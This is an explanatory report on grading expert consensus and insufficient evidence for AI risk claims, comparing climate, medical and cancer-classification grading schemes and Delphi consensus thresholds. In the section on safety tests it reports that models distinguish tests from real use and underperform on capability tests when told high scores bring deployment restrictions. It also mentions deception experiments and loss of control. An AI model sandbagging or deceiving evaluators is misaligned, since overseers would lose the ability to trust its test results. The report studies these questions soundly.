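# How expert agreement on AI risk claims is graded when evidence is insufficient

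## What does it mean for experts to agree, to disagree, or not to know?

Governments and companies that must decide what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask experts which harms are likely and how bad they would be. To answer, researchers survey specialists, compile lists of risks sorted by category, and sit on panels that assess the scientific literature for governments. In each case, someone has to record how far the experts agree. For many claims about AI, they should record that the experts do not agree, or that nobody has the evidence to say.

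The difference affects what a government can do. If experts agree, it can base its plans on their answer. If the evidence is missing, it can pay for research. If experts have evidence and still disagree, more of the same research may not help, and someone has to find out what the disagreement is about. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel with a mandate to document consensus, disagreements and gaps in knowledge. The panel published its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

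### The three situations

A claim is a statement about an AI harm specific enough for someone to judge it true, false, or more or less probable. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI really is and what impact it can have. That is hard to dispute but too broad to be much use, because experts who would never agree on "the impact of AI" may agree on dozens of narrower claims.

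Consensus is agreement among qualified experts that meets a stated rule, such as a minimum share of them giving nearly the same rating. An example is the claim that people use AI to produce material for scams and to make intimate images of others without their consent. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it is well documented that such harms occur. Over 100 experts guided that report through rounds of review and comment, not a vote, so the example fits the definition only loosely. The agreement is also limited to whether these harms occur. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the same passage that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited.

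A finding of insufficient evidence means that the available studies and observations cannot support a judgement either way. One example is whether chatbots cause mental illness. Journalists have described people who became psychotic or killed themselves while using chatbots heavily or in distress, but Bengio and colleagues found no systematic studies and no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported several severe incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that echo a user's beliefs regardless of accuracy. Even a long list of cases cannot show how many of those people would have fallen ill anyway.

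Absence of consensus is a finding that experts hold definite but conflicting judgements, not that they don't know. The standard AI example is "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think them implausible because AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

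Experts can also agree that the evidence is insufficient. The United Nations panel lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as how AI affects the labour market and how large the risk is that AI helps someone cause a pandemic. The panel's members broadly endorse the whole report, including this list.

### Evidence, agreement, probability and severity

A phrase like "experts are concerned about this risk" can conflate four separate things: the amount and quality of the evidence, how closely the experts agree, how probable the harm is, and how severe it would be.

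Probability and evidence are perhaps the easiest to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads will put the chance of heads at 50%. Someone new to the coin, who suspects it may be bent, may also say 50%. If they then see ten heads in a row, the newcomer should change that estimate a lot and the veteran hardly at all. Confidence is the usual word for how well founded a finding is, as distinct from how probable the event is, and medicine and climate science have formal scales for it.

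Severity also needs to be recorded separately from probability. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance to a harm of 1,000 units, and another gives a 50% chance to a harm of 20 units. Both estimates give an expected harm of 10 units. If a survey's only question were "How big is this risk?", the two experts would be recorded as agreeing, even though they disagree about both the probability and the severity of the harm.

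A process that publishes only what every expert accepts would also tend to cover the worst AI risks least, because experts disagree most about the extreme ones. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, reports a similar criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research: its authors can most easily agree on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so their reports may omit or play down extreme possibilities.

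Some writers define consensus in a way that requires evidence. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field based on rigorous evidence that has accumulated over time, and rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and methodologically sound methods. Velasco and colleagues likewise treat consensus as the endpoint of a rigorous evaluation of evidence. A survey, however, measures only agreement. If 90% of a panel give the same rating, the panel meets the survey's rule for consensus regardless of what the ratings are based on, and a reader who takes "consensus" in the stronger sense will infer more than the survey shows.

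### Three panels with the same average

Suppose there are three panels of 100 experts. Every expert rates the same claim from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The claim might be that AI will help an untrained person build a biological weapon within five years.

| Panel | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Number who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 50 answer 1, 50 answer 5 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
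| United | All answer 3 | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly unsure | 70 answer "don't know", the other 30 average 3 | 3 | Anywhere from 0 to 2 | 30 |

A report that gives only the mean shows 3 for all three panels. That is accurate for the united panel, but no member of the split panel holds that view. Because the claim is factual, at least half of the split panel must be badly wrong. The split panel's standard deviation, which measures how far answers lie from the mean, is as large as a scale from 1 to 5 allows. Reporting the median instead would not help, because the midpoint between the 50th answer (a 1) and the 51st (a 5) is also 3.

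The mostly unsure panel's mean describes only the 30 people who gave ratings. If the other 70 had given ratings too, the panel's mean could have been anywhere from 1.6 (if they all answered 1) to 4.4 (if they all answered 5). The mean also doesn't show whether the 30 agree among themselves; they might all have answered 3, or 15 might have answered 1 and 15 answered 5.

The mean alone leaves out how widely the answers varied and how many experts declined to answer, so readers can't tell from it what to do next. If the panel is split, someone has to find out why the two camps differ, but if most of the experts are unsure, the next step is research or a panel of different experts.

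Printing the full distribution fixes most of this. But if the questionnaire has no "don't know" option, many of the 70 will probably pick the middle of the scale, and an unsure panel will appear to agree. "Don't know" is also ambiguous. A machine-learning researcher may give that answer about biological weapons because there are no good studies or because the question is outside their own field. Only a review of the studies can distinguish these cases, so a survey alone cannot establish that the evidence is insufficient.

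### Agreement without evidence, and evidence without agreement

The united panel's numbers don't show why 100 people chose 3. They may have weighed a large literature or all read the same two papers. Many experts can also share an expectation that turns out wrong. For example, the United Nations panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

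Experts sometimes agree on how to measure a risk but disagree about its size. Bommasani gives the example of openness in AI, which includes releasing models for anyone to download. There is broad consensus that the right thing to assess is marginal risk, meaning the harm that openness adds beyond what people could already do without it. Experts still disagree about how large that marginal risk currently is. Researchers can use the consensus to decide what to study, but it gives a government no reason to think the risk is either large or small.

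Experts can also disagree when there is a good deal of evidence, most clearly about jobs. The United Nations panel compares a relative fall of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show effects near zero. It interprets the difference as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The review by Bengio and colleagues suggests that part of the conflict arises because the findings cover different groups of workers. A national study of the United States also found no link between AI and overall employment, while the declines appear among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, so both findings can be true in the same country.

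The rest of the dispute is about the future, which new employment figures will do less to settle. Economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The United Nations panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters estimated US productivity growth. The economists' median estimate for 2030 was about 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. But the vast majority of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario. If they learned that AI was advancing rapidly, most would presumably raise their estimates, but the estimates wouldn't end up much closer together.

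Other disputes continue after scientists agree on the evidence, because they concern values. Velasco and colleagues recount that, after decades of studies, scientists converged on the view that approved genetically modified crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones. The global debate went on, but it is now mostly about ethics, economics and governance, which feeding trials cannot settle.

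### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

"There is no evidence that this AI system causes harm" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Finding nothing is evidence of no harm only if the search would probably have found any harm that existed.

A small study can easily miss a rare harm. OpenAI's own data, which Bengio and colleagues cite, indicate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot played any part. But suppose that some chatbot did cause a crisis in 0.07% of its users. A study of 300 randomly chosen users would still find no cases about 81% of the time (0.9993^300), so finding none is the likely result whether or not the harm exists. A study of 10,000 users would find seven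 cases on average and would miss them all less than once in a thousand tries, so finding none would be meaningful evidence that the chatbot does not cause crises at that rate.

Safety tests on AI models face the same difficulty. Suppose that a harmless model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes nine times in ten. A pass then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by only a tenth. If a dangerous model would pass just one time in twenty, a pass divides those odds by twenty. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to fear that many current tests are the weaker kind. Models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

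It is also a mistake to conclude that a risk is real because tests could not rule it out. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That result reflects the limits of the tests. It may be a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would give such help.

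### Why AI claims raise the problem so often

One reason is that AI changes quickly. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, which is about three- to eightfold growth in a year. A careful study of how people use a chatbot may take a year to run and publish, and by then it describes a system that many users no longer use. Evidence about AI goes out of date in a way that evidence about, say, asbestos does not. This is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

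Many of the harms also have no past cases, so experts have little against which to check their estimates. Insurers can count past house fires, for example, but people have never permanently lost control of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement on risks of this type, such as misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and the centralisation of power.

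Much of the evidence that does exist belongs to the companies that build the systems. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some laws now require disclosures, but government experts still mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel. Outside researchers can't easily check OpenAI's figure of 0.07% because they have little access to real conversations with chatbots.

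## How do medicine and climate science grade claims when the evidence is thin?

Climate scientists, doctors and cancer researchers have had to publish findings on thin evidence for decades, and they have written rules for doing it. Four sets of these rules are useful to compare with how AI risk claims are graded. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has rules for the scientists who write its reports. Panels that write medical guidelines use a method called GRADE. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades screening tests and other preventive care, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) grades chemicals and other possible causes of cancer.

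All four systems let experts record that the evidence is weak. They differ in whether readers can tell weak evidence from conflicting evidence, and whether the grade comes with advice.

### Separate ratings for evidence and agreement

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks each team of authors to rate the evidence and agreement for a finding. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells.

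Authors can then convert a finding's place in the grid into one of five confidence levels (very low, low, medium, high or very high). Confidence should generally rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably give different levels to findings in the same cell. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, they should give either a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two ratings is at its highest level, they should give a confidence level or a probability when they can, and otherwise report the two ratings.

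Probability has a separate scale, which Mastrandrea and colleagues call likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some ranges fall within others, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors who know enough to give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, should give it instead of the words.

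How much authors may state depends on how much they know. Suppose a team is assessing how rainfall in a region will change. If the processes behind rainfall there are poorly known, the team should give only the evidence and agreement ratings. If it knows that rainfall will rise but has little idea by how much, it should add a confidence level when possible. If it can give a range for the increase, it should try to attach a probability to that range. It should state the probability of a particular outcome only if it has high or very high confidence in the finding.

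Authors who meet that condition needn't mention their confidence, so a reader who sees "very likely" on its own is supposed to infer that confidence is high. Another paragraph of the note is looser and seems to allow a likelihood at lower confidence if the authors state the confidence level.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin should report limited evidence rather than a probability near 50%.

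But Mastrandrea and colleagues never define whose agreement they mean. It could be among the chapter's authors, experts in the field, or published studies. Consistency is already one of the four properties of evidence, so two contradictory studies might lower the evidence rating, the agreement rating, or both.

### Certainty kept apart from advice

IPCC authors assess what is known and leave policy to governments, but medical panels have to advise doctors, who may have to act even when the evidence is weak. According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), many older grading systems did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the advice. The GRADE Working Group, which began in 2000, made that separation the defining feature of its method.

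Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for one outcome at a time, such as deaths within a year, as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. According to the World Health Organization's summary of the method, the rating always starts from the design of the studies. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low.

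Five problems can lower the rating:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- indirectness, for example because the studies covered different patients from the ones in question
- imprecision, often because the studies were small
- inconsistency between results
- publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence for any of three reasons: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the likely biases would have hidden it rather than created it.

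Suppose three small trials of a drug give conflicting results. Reviewers might lower the rating one level for imprecision and one for inconsistency. The evidence would then be rated "low", the level at which observational studies start.

Panels judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines 15. Going from evidence to recommendation*, say that a panel should weigh the size of the effects, the confidence in those estimates, what patients value, and cost. Good evidence can therefore lead to a weak recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a type of lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove. Several randomised trials show, with high certainty, that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average. The chemotherapy is also harmful and burdensome, so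 a panel may recommend it only weakly and expect different patients to make different choices.

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025), a help page for people who write guidelines with its software, generally discourages strong advice based on weak evidence but lists five exceptions. In all five, the guideline panel would feel little regret if later evidence showed the advice to be wrong.

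- Weak evidence suggests that a treatment may save someone whose life is in danger. Andrews and colleagues give the example of plasma or vitamin K for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is bleeding inside the skull.
- The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is certain.
- Two options may be equally good, and one is clearly less risky or cheaper.
- Two options certainly have similar benefits, and one may be riskier or more expensive.
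- The treatment might do catastrophic harm. The Endocrine Society, for example, recommended against testosterone supplements for men with prostate cancer, because low-certainty evidence suggests that testosterone helps the cancer spread.

Although the evidence is weak in both cases, doctors give treatment in the warfarin case and refuse it in the testosterone case. So a doctor can't tell from a "low" rating alone whether to treat. That depends on the possible harms of treating and of not treating.

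### Grades that mean "we can't tell"

A GRADE panel may still give advice based on an estimate whose certainty it rates "very low". The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) stops before giving advice when the evidence is too thin. Its members grade a service by judging how large its net benefit is (its benefits minus its harms) and how certain they are about that.

| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
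|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The "I" stands for insufficient. In an I statement, the members report that they cannot determine the balance of benefits and harms, and they make no recommendation.

Unlike an I statement, grades C and D are findings, though none of the three tells doctors to offer the service to everyone. A grade of C means the members are at least moderately certain that the benefit is small, so doctors should offer the service selectively. A grade of D means they are at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, so doctors should discourage it. After an I statement, a doctor may still offer the service but should make sure the patient understands the uncertainty.

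MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* reminds physicians that an I (insufficient evidence) statement is not a recommendation against a service. Other organisations often recommend services to which the Task Force has given an I. The US National Institutes of Health published a list of the statements, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, as a resource for prevention researchers. One entry is ultrasound screening for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery in women aged 65 to 75 who have smoked.

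Under the USPSTF manual, members may not substitute expert opinion or clinical experience for missing studies. IPCC authors, by contrast, may base a likelihood on a structured survey of experts. The USPSTF does accept weaker evidence for harms than for benefits, because doctors have a special duty not to harm people who came to them without symptoms.

IARC's equivalent of the I statement is Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". Under the rules in IARC (2019), a working group of scientists meets for about eight days to assess whether an agent causes cancer, using studies of people, animals and mechanisms, such as whether the agent damages DNA. The scientists then place the agent in Group 1 (carcinogenic), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3.

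IARC can place an agent above Group 3 even when the evidence from people is inadequate. In June 2026 a working group evaluated three phthalates, chemicals used mainly to make PVC flexible. IARC (2026) reports that for all three, the evidence from people was inadequate but the evidence on mechanism was strong. The evidence from animals was sufficient for two of them and limited for the other. The working group put all three in Group 2B. Under IARC's rules, the two with sufficient animal evidence would have gone into Group 2A if the strong evidence on mechanism had come from human cells.

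Group 3 contains the agents that fit in no other group. IARC warns that a Group 3 classification doesn't mean an agent is safe, and that it often reflects large gaps in the research. But the group also includes agents that cause cancer in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, and agents that researchers have studied well without finding any sign that they cause cancer. The working group may add a sentence explaining that an agent is well studied, but the agent still goes in Group 3.

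IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", for agents with evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity in both people and animals, according to its *Monographs Q&A*. The 2019 rules reduced the five groups to four, as BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC* explains. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019) concluded that about a quarter of the chemicals in Group 3 belonged in Group 4. These chemicals were in Group 3 while Group 4 still existed, so working groups were apparently reluctant to use Group 4.

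IARC working groups are understandably reluctant to conclude that the human evidence suggests a lack of carcinogenicity. To do so, they need several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures people encounter and consistently show no link to cancer. Even then, IARC adds, the studies cannot rule out a very small risk.

In July 2026, IARC's database listed 498 agents in Group 3, 47% of the 1,060 it had classified. That share understates how much is unknown, because IARC evaluates a new agent only if there is some evidence to assess and leaves chemicals that nobody has studied unclassified.

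### Why IARC grades hazard

IARC working groups grade how strong the evidence is that an agent is a hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer. They don't grade risk, which is the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure, so an agent's group doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. The terms "probably" (Group 2A) and "possibly" (Group 2B) have no numerical meaning and show only that the evidence is stronger for Group 2A.

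IARC establishes whether an agent can cause cancer and leaves national authorities to estimate how many cases to expect and decide what to do about them. It does this partly because exposure varies between countries and jobs, and for many populations nobody has measured it. An agent with a small effect may also cause many cases if millions of people are exposed to it.

Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon. Red meat is in Group 2A. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) attributes that classification to limited evidence from observational studies of bowel cancer and strong evidence on mechanism. If better studies moved red meat into Group 1, scientists would be surer of the link, but red meat would be no more dangerous than before.

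### Conflicting studies and conflicting experts

| System | Too few or poor studies | Studies that contradict each other | Experts who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Lower evidence rating | Lower evidence rating, and perhaps lower agreement | Lower agreement rating |
| GRADE | Lower certainty | Lower certainty, unless reviewers can explain the conflict | No separate rating |
| USPSTF | I statement | I statement | Two-thirds vote, with no minority report |
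| IARC | "Inadequate" evidence | "Inadequate" evidence | One classification, sometimes with a summary of other views |

The Task Force and IARC each put thin evidence and conflicting evidence in the same category. The Task Force issues an I statement when evidence is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting". IARC calls human evidence inadequate if there are no data, if the studies are poor, or if the studies are good but inconsistent. This may not matter much to a doctor, who faces the same uncertainty either way, but it matters more to someone deciding what to study next, because another study may not settle a conflict among several good ones.

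GRADE's final rating also merges the two, since evidence from small studies and evidence from contradictory ones can both be rated "low". But reviewers are supposed to state the judgements behind the rating, and to look for an explanation before they count a conflict as a weakness. Under *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), they first look at how far apart the studies' estimates are and how much their margins of error overlap. They then check where the estimates lie in relation to a threshold, such as no effect or the smallest effect that patients would care about. If one study finds a large benefit and another a very large one, the estimates differ but both indicate that the treatment helps.

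Reviewers also test whether differences between patients explain differences in results. For example, a drug may work in younger people but not in older ones. If that explanation is credible, Guyatt and colleagues have reviewers summarise and rate the evidence for each group separately, which may replace one uncertain finding with two fairly certain ones. If there is no credible explanation, reviewers write a single summary and lower the rating if necessary.

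None of this records disagreement between experts who have read the same studies. The IPCC's agreement rating can show it, though there is doubt about what "agreement" means. An IARC working group tries to reach consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The chair may poll the members if it isn't clear whether they agree. When members interpret the science in substantially different ways, the group may publish the alternative views, the reasons for them and roughly how much support each had.

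The Task Force discloses much less. A grade passes if two thirds of the current members vote for it, and the minutes record the result but not the vote count. If the Task Force had 15 members, a doctor could not tell whether a grade passed by 10 votes to 5 or by 15 to 0.

### How people read and use the scales

Defining likelihood words precisely doesn't guarantee that readers will use the definitions. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret these words differently depending on how serious they think the outcome would be. For example, they might take "unlikely" to mean about 10% for one outcome and about 30% for another, both of which fit the official range of 0–33%. People also react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. Authors can avoid this framing effect by reporting both numbers.

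Readers often mistake IARC's groups for a ranking of danger. Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* is a guide for people who have seen such headlines. IARC may have contributed to the confusion, because the title of its series referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" until 2019 and now refers to the identification of "hazards".

The experts who assign the grades also have trouble using the scales. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one goal of the 2010 note was to distinguish the scales more clearly and make their use more consistent, but it seems to have succeeded only partly. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood studied how authors interpreted and applied the scales in the three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment Report. He notes that critics had found inconsistent use in the Fifth Assessment Report and that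 the distinctions between the three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remained unclear. The IPCC nevertheless still uses the 2010 note, according to Al Khourdajie's *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (2025).

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* also criticises the framework as hard to apply, and says that confidence levels often rest on expert judgement instead of a repeatable process. The paper recommends basing the levels on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and assess studies by a fixed procedure. That would help most where there are many studies, and reading them all is getting harder. Al Khourdajie cites an estimate that the number of studies in the IPCC's first assessment was equal to about 60% of the indexed climate literature, compared with about 15% for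 the sixth. Some of that decline may reflect careful selection, but authors who rate evidence as "limited" now have more reason to worry about studies they have missed.

How a group deliberates can also affect the grade. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors can stay too close to the numbers in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. The Task Force, by contrast, votes by voice, hand or email, and never by secret ballot.

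Schünemann and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Mustafa and colleagues as evidence that reviewers with suitable training can use GRADE to rate the quality of evidence reliably, although they expect some legitimate disagreements to remain. Reliability here means only that different reviewers tend to give the same rating. To find out whether the ratings are right, someone would have to check whether later studies overturn findings rated "low" more often than those rated "high".

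### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's grid is probably the easiest of these tools to apply to AI, because authors can fill it in without trials or past cases. Loss of control would presumably get "limited evidence, low agreement", and under the IPCC's rules the authors would stop there. The grid works less well for the claim that chatbots cause mental illness. If most experts have declined to take a position on a claim, there isn't much agreement or disagreement to rate, and an I statement would describe the situation better.

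AI panels could also adopt the IPCC's advice on findings that depend on other findings. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest grading the cause and the effect separately, especially when the outcome would be severe. For loss of control, a panel could grade the claim that AI systems will become capable of evading human oversight separately from the claim that people would be unable to regain control if the systems did evade it. Two experts might agree about the second claim and differ only about the first, and a single grade for the whole scenario wouldn't show where they disagree.

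IARC's treatment of the phthalates suggests how to grade laboratory results when there are no human cases. Experiments in which an AI model deceives its testers are a little like the evidence on mechanism. They can show that a model is capable of something harmful before anyone has been harmed, and a panel could grade that evidence without estimating how often the harm will happen. As with bacon and tobacco, though, a list of AI hazards graded this way would not show which are large.

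GRADE's procedure for conflicting studies would suit the research on AI and jobs. If country or workers' age explained why the American and Danish findings conflict, reviewers would rate the evidence for each group separately.

GRADE's certainty levels are less useful for the most extreme claims. Researchers can't run a randomized trial of human extinction as they can of chatbot use, so the evidence on extreme harms comes mostly from theory, simulated settings and current models. Reviewers would mark that evidence down heavily for indirectness and rate nearly every claim about catastrophe "very low". Those ratings might well be accurate, but they wouldn't distinguish better-supported claims from weaker ones.

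The likelihood scale has a similar problem at its low end, where "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance. For a harm that could kill billions of people, the expected number of deaths would differ by a factor of 10,000. The IPCC also requires high confidence for using these terms, so without it authors should not describe extinction from AI as either "likely" or "very unlikely".

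Because evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, a grade would also have to state which systems it covers and when the panel assigned it. IPCC assessment cycles take five to seven years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slowest rate the United Nations panel cites, it would double about ten times in a six-year cycle. Velasco and colleagues conclude that panels on AI need to report faster than traditional ones.

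IARC's working groups generally use only published studies. A company that wants a working group to consider its unpublished research on a pesticide or a drug has to make enough of it public for outsiders to check the methods and look for selective reporting. An AI panel with the same rule would have to set aside many of the test results that developers now release only in summary. It would probably grade more claims "inadequate", at least until developers published more.

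IARC also lets experts with conflicts of interest attend as "invited specialists". They may join the discussion and help describe how people are exposed to an agent, but they may not write about the cancer data or take part in the classification. An AI panel could treat developers' employees the same way. It would still hear from the people who know the systems best, but it would have to find other experts who understand those systems well enough to grade the claims.

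## When does a set of expert ratings count as a consensus?

The chair of an IARC working group can judge from the discussion whether the members broadly agree. Researchers who survey experts by questionnaire have only the ratings, so they need a consensus threshold, a numerical rule for deciding whether the experts agree. Researchers use many different thresholds, and the same ratings can meet one but not another.

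### How a Delphi study works

Many of these rules come from Delphi studies, which are surveys in several rounds. Experts see the group's anonymous answers after each round and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s for forecasting, and it is now common in medicine. The 2026 survey of 272 experts on AI risks was a Delphi study.

*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. A typical study had about 30 experts. In the first round, they rated a few dozen statements, most often on a five-point scale, and could usually add comments. About a fifth of the studies began with open questions instead, which let experts raise points the organisers hadn't thought of.

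The organisers then sent everyone a summary of the group's answers. In nearly half of the studies, they also reminded each expert of their own previous answer. In the second round, the experts rated the statements again and could keep or change their ratings. The questionnaire tended to get shorter each round, and some organisers dropped statements that had already met the threshold.

Just over half of the studies ran three rounds, and most of the others stopped after two. Ideally, a study ends when the experts stop changing their answers, whether or not they agree. Only 9% of the studies reported using this rule, while 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds.

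### The same ratings under different rules

The most common kind of rule sets a minimum percentage. For example, organisers may declare a consensus if at least 75% of the experts answer 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may instead require a large share of the answers to lie within one point of the median, wherever it falls, and may also require many experts to give exactly the median rating.

Organisers can also set a limit on the interquartile range, which is the width of the range left after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. On a five-point scale, the limit might be 1. None of these rules combines the ratings into a single best estimate, the way pooling combines probabilities.

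Suppose four panels of 100 experts rate how likely some harm is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C | Panel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who answer 5 | 62 | 40 | 76 | 0 |
| Experts who answer 4 | 30 | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Experts who answer 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Experts who answer 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Experts who answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
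| **At least 75% answer 4 or 5** | Pass (92%) | Pass (95%) | Pass (76%) | Fail (45%) |
| **At least 90% within one point of the median** | Pass (92%) | Pass (100%) | Fail (76%) | Pass (100%) |
| **At least 90% within one point, and more than 60% on the median** | Pass (62% on it) | Fail (55% on it) | Fail (76% within one point) | Fail (10% on it) |
| **Interquartile range of 1 or less** | Pass (1) | Pass (1) | Pass (0) | Fail (2) |

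Panel B fails the rule that requires more than 60% of ratings to be at the median, although nobody in it rated the harm below 3. Panel A passes, although three of its members think the harm unlikely or very unlikely. Panel B's answers are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.57 compared with 0.77 for Panel A. It fails only because its members are divided between "likely" and "very likely". That division doesn't matter to a government that only wants to know whether to expect the harm, but it might matter to an insurer setting a price.

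Panel D shows the reason for such a condition. Its members are evenly divided between "likely" and "unlikely", yet every answer is within one point of the median. This is because the median is 3, and three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3.

In Panel C, almost a quarter of the experts gave the opposite answer from everyone else. The panel still meets the 75% threshold, and its interquartile range is zero because the calculation leaves out the lowest quarter of the ratings, which includes those of all 24 dissenters. Some organisers guard against this by setting a separate limit on disagreement. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree with an item and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly.

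### The RAND/UCLA test of disagreement

All of these rules test for agreement. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method that tests for disagreement instead. Doctors on a panel rate how appropriate a procedure is for a certain kind of patient, from 1 to 9. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate. The doctors rate once on their own, meet to discuss the results, and rate again. The moderator tells them they don't have to agree.

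Under the original rule, a panel of nine disagreed if at least three members gave ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three gave ratings of 7 to 9. A later formula works for panels of any size:

1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The distance between them is the interpercentile range (IPR).
2. Find the midpoint of that range, and measure how far it is from 5, the middle of the scale. This distance is the asymmetry.
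3. Calculate the limit, known as the IPRAS (the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry): IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry.
4. If the IPR is larger than the IPRAS, the panel disagrees.

*Core outcome set for behavioural weight management interventions for adults* expresses the same test as a ratio, with disagreement when the IPR divided by the IPRAS is greater than 1.

The limit is lower when the ratings centre on the middle of the scale. Suppose one panel's percentiles are 3 and 7, and another's are 5 and 9. Both have an IPR of 4. For the panel centred on 5, the asymmetry is 0 and the limit is 2.35, so the panel disagrees. For the panel centred on 7, the asymmetry is 2 and the limit is 5.35, so it doesn't. This makes sense because the first panel's range runs from "inappropriate" to "appropriate", while the second's runs only from "uncertain" to "appropriate". The formula's developers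 chose the numbers 2.35 and 1.5 only because they best reproduced the results of the original rule.

The test can also miss a minority who disagree. If 76 experts answered 9 and 24 answered 1, both percentiles would be 9 and the IPR would be zero.

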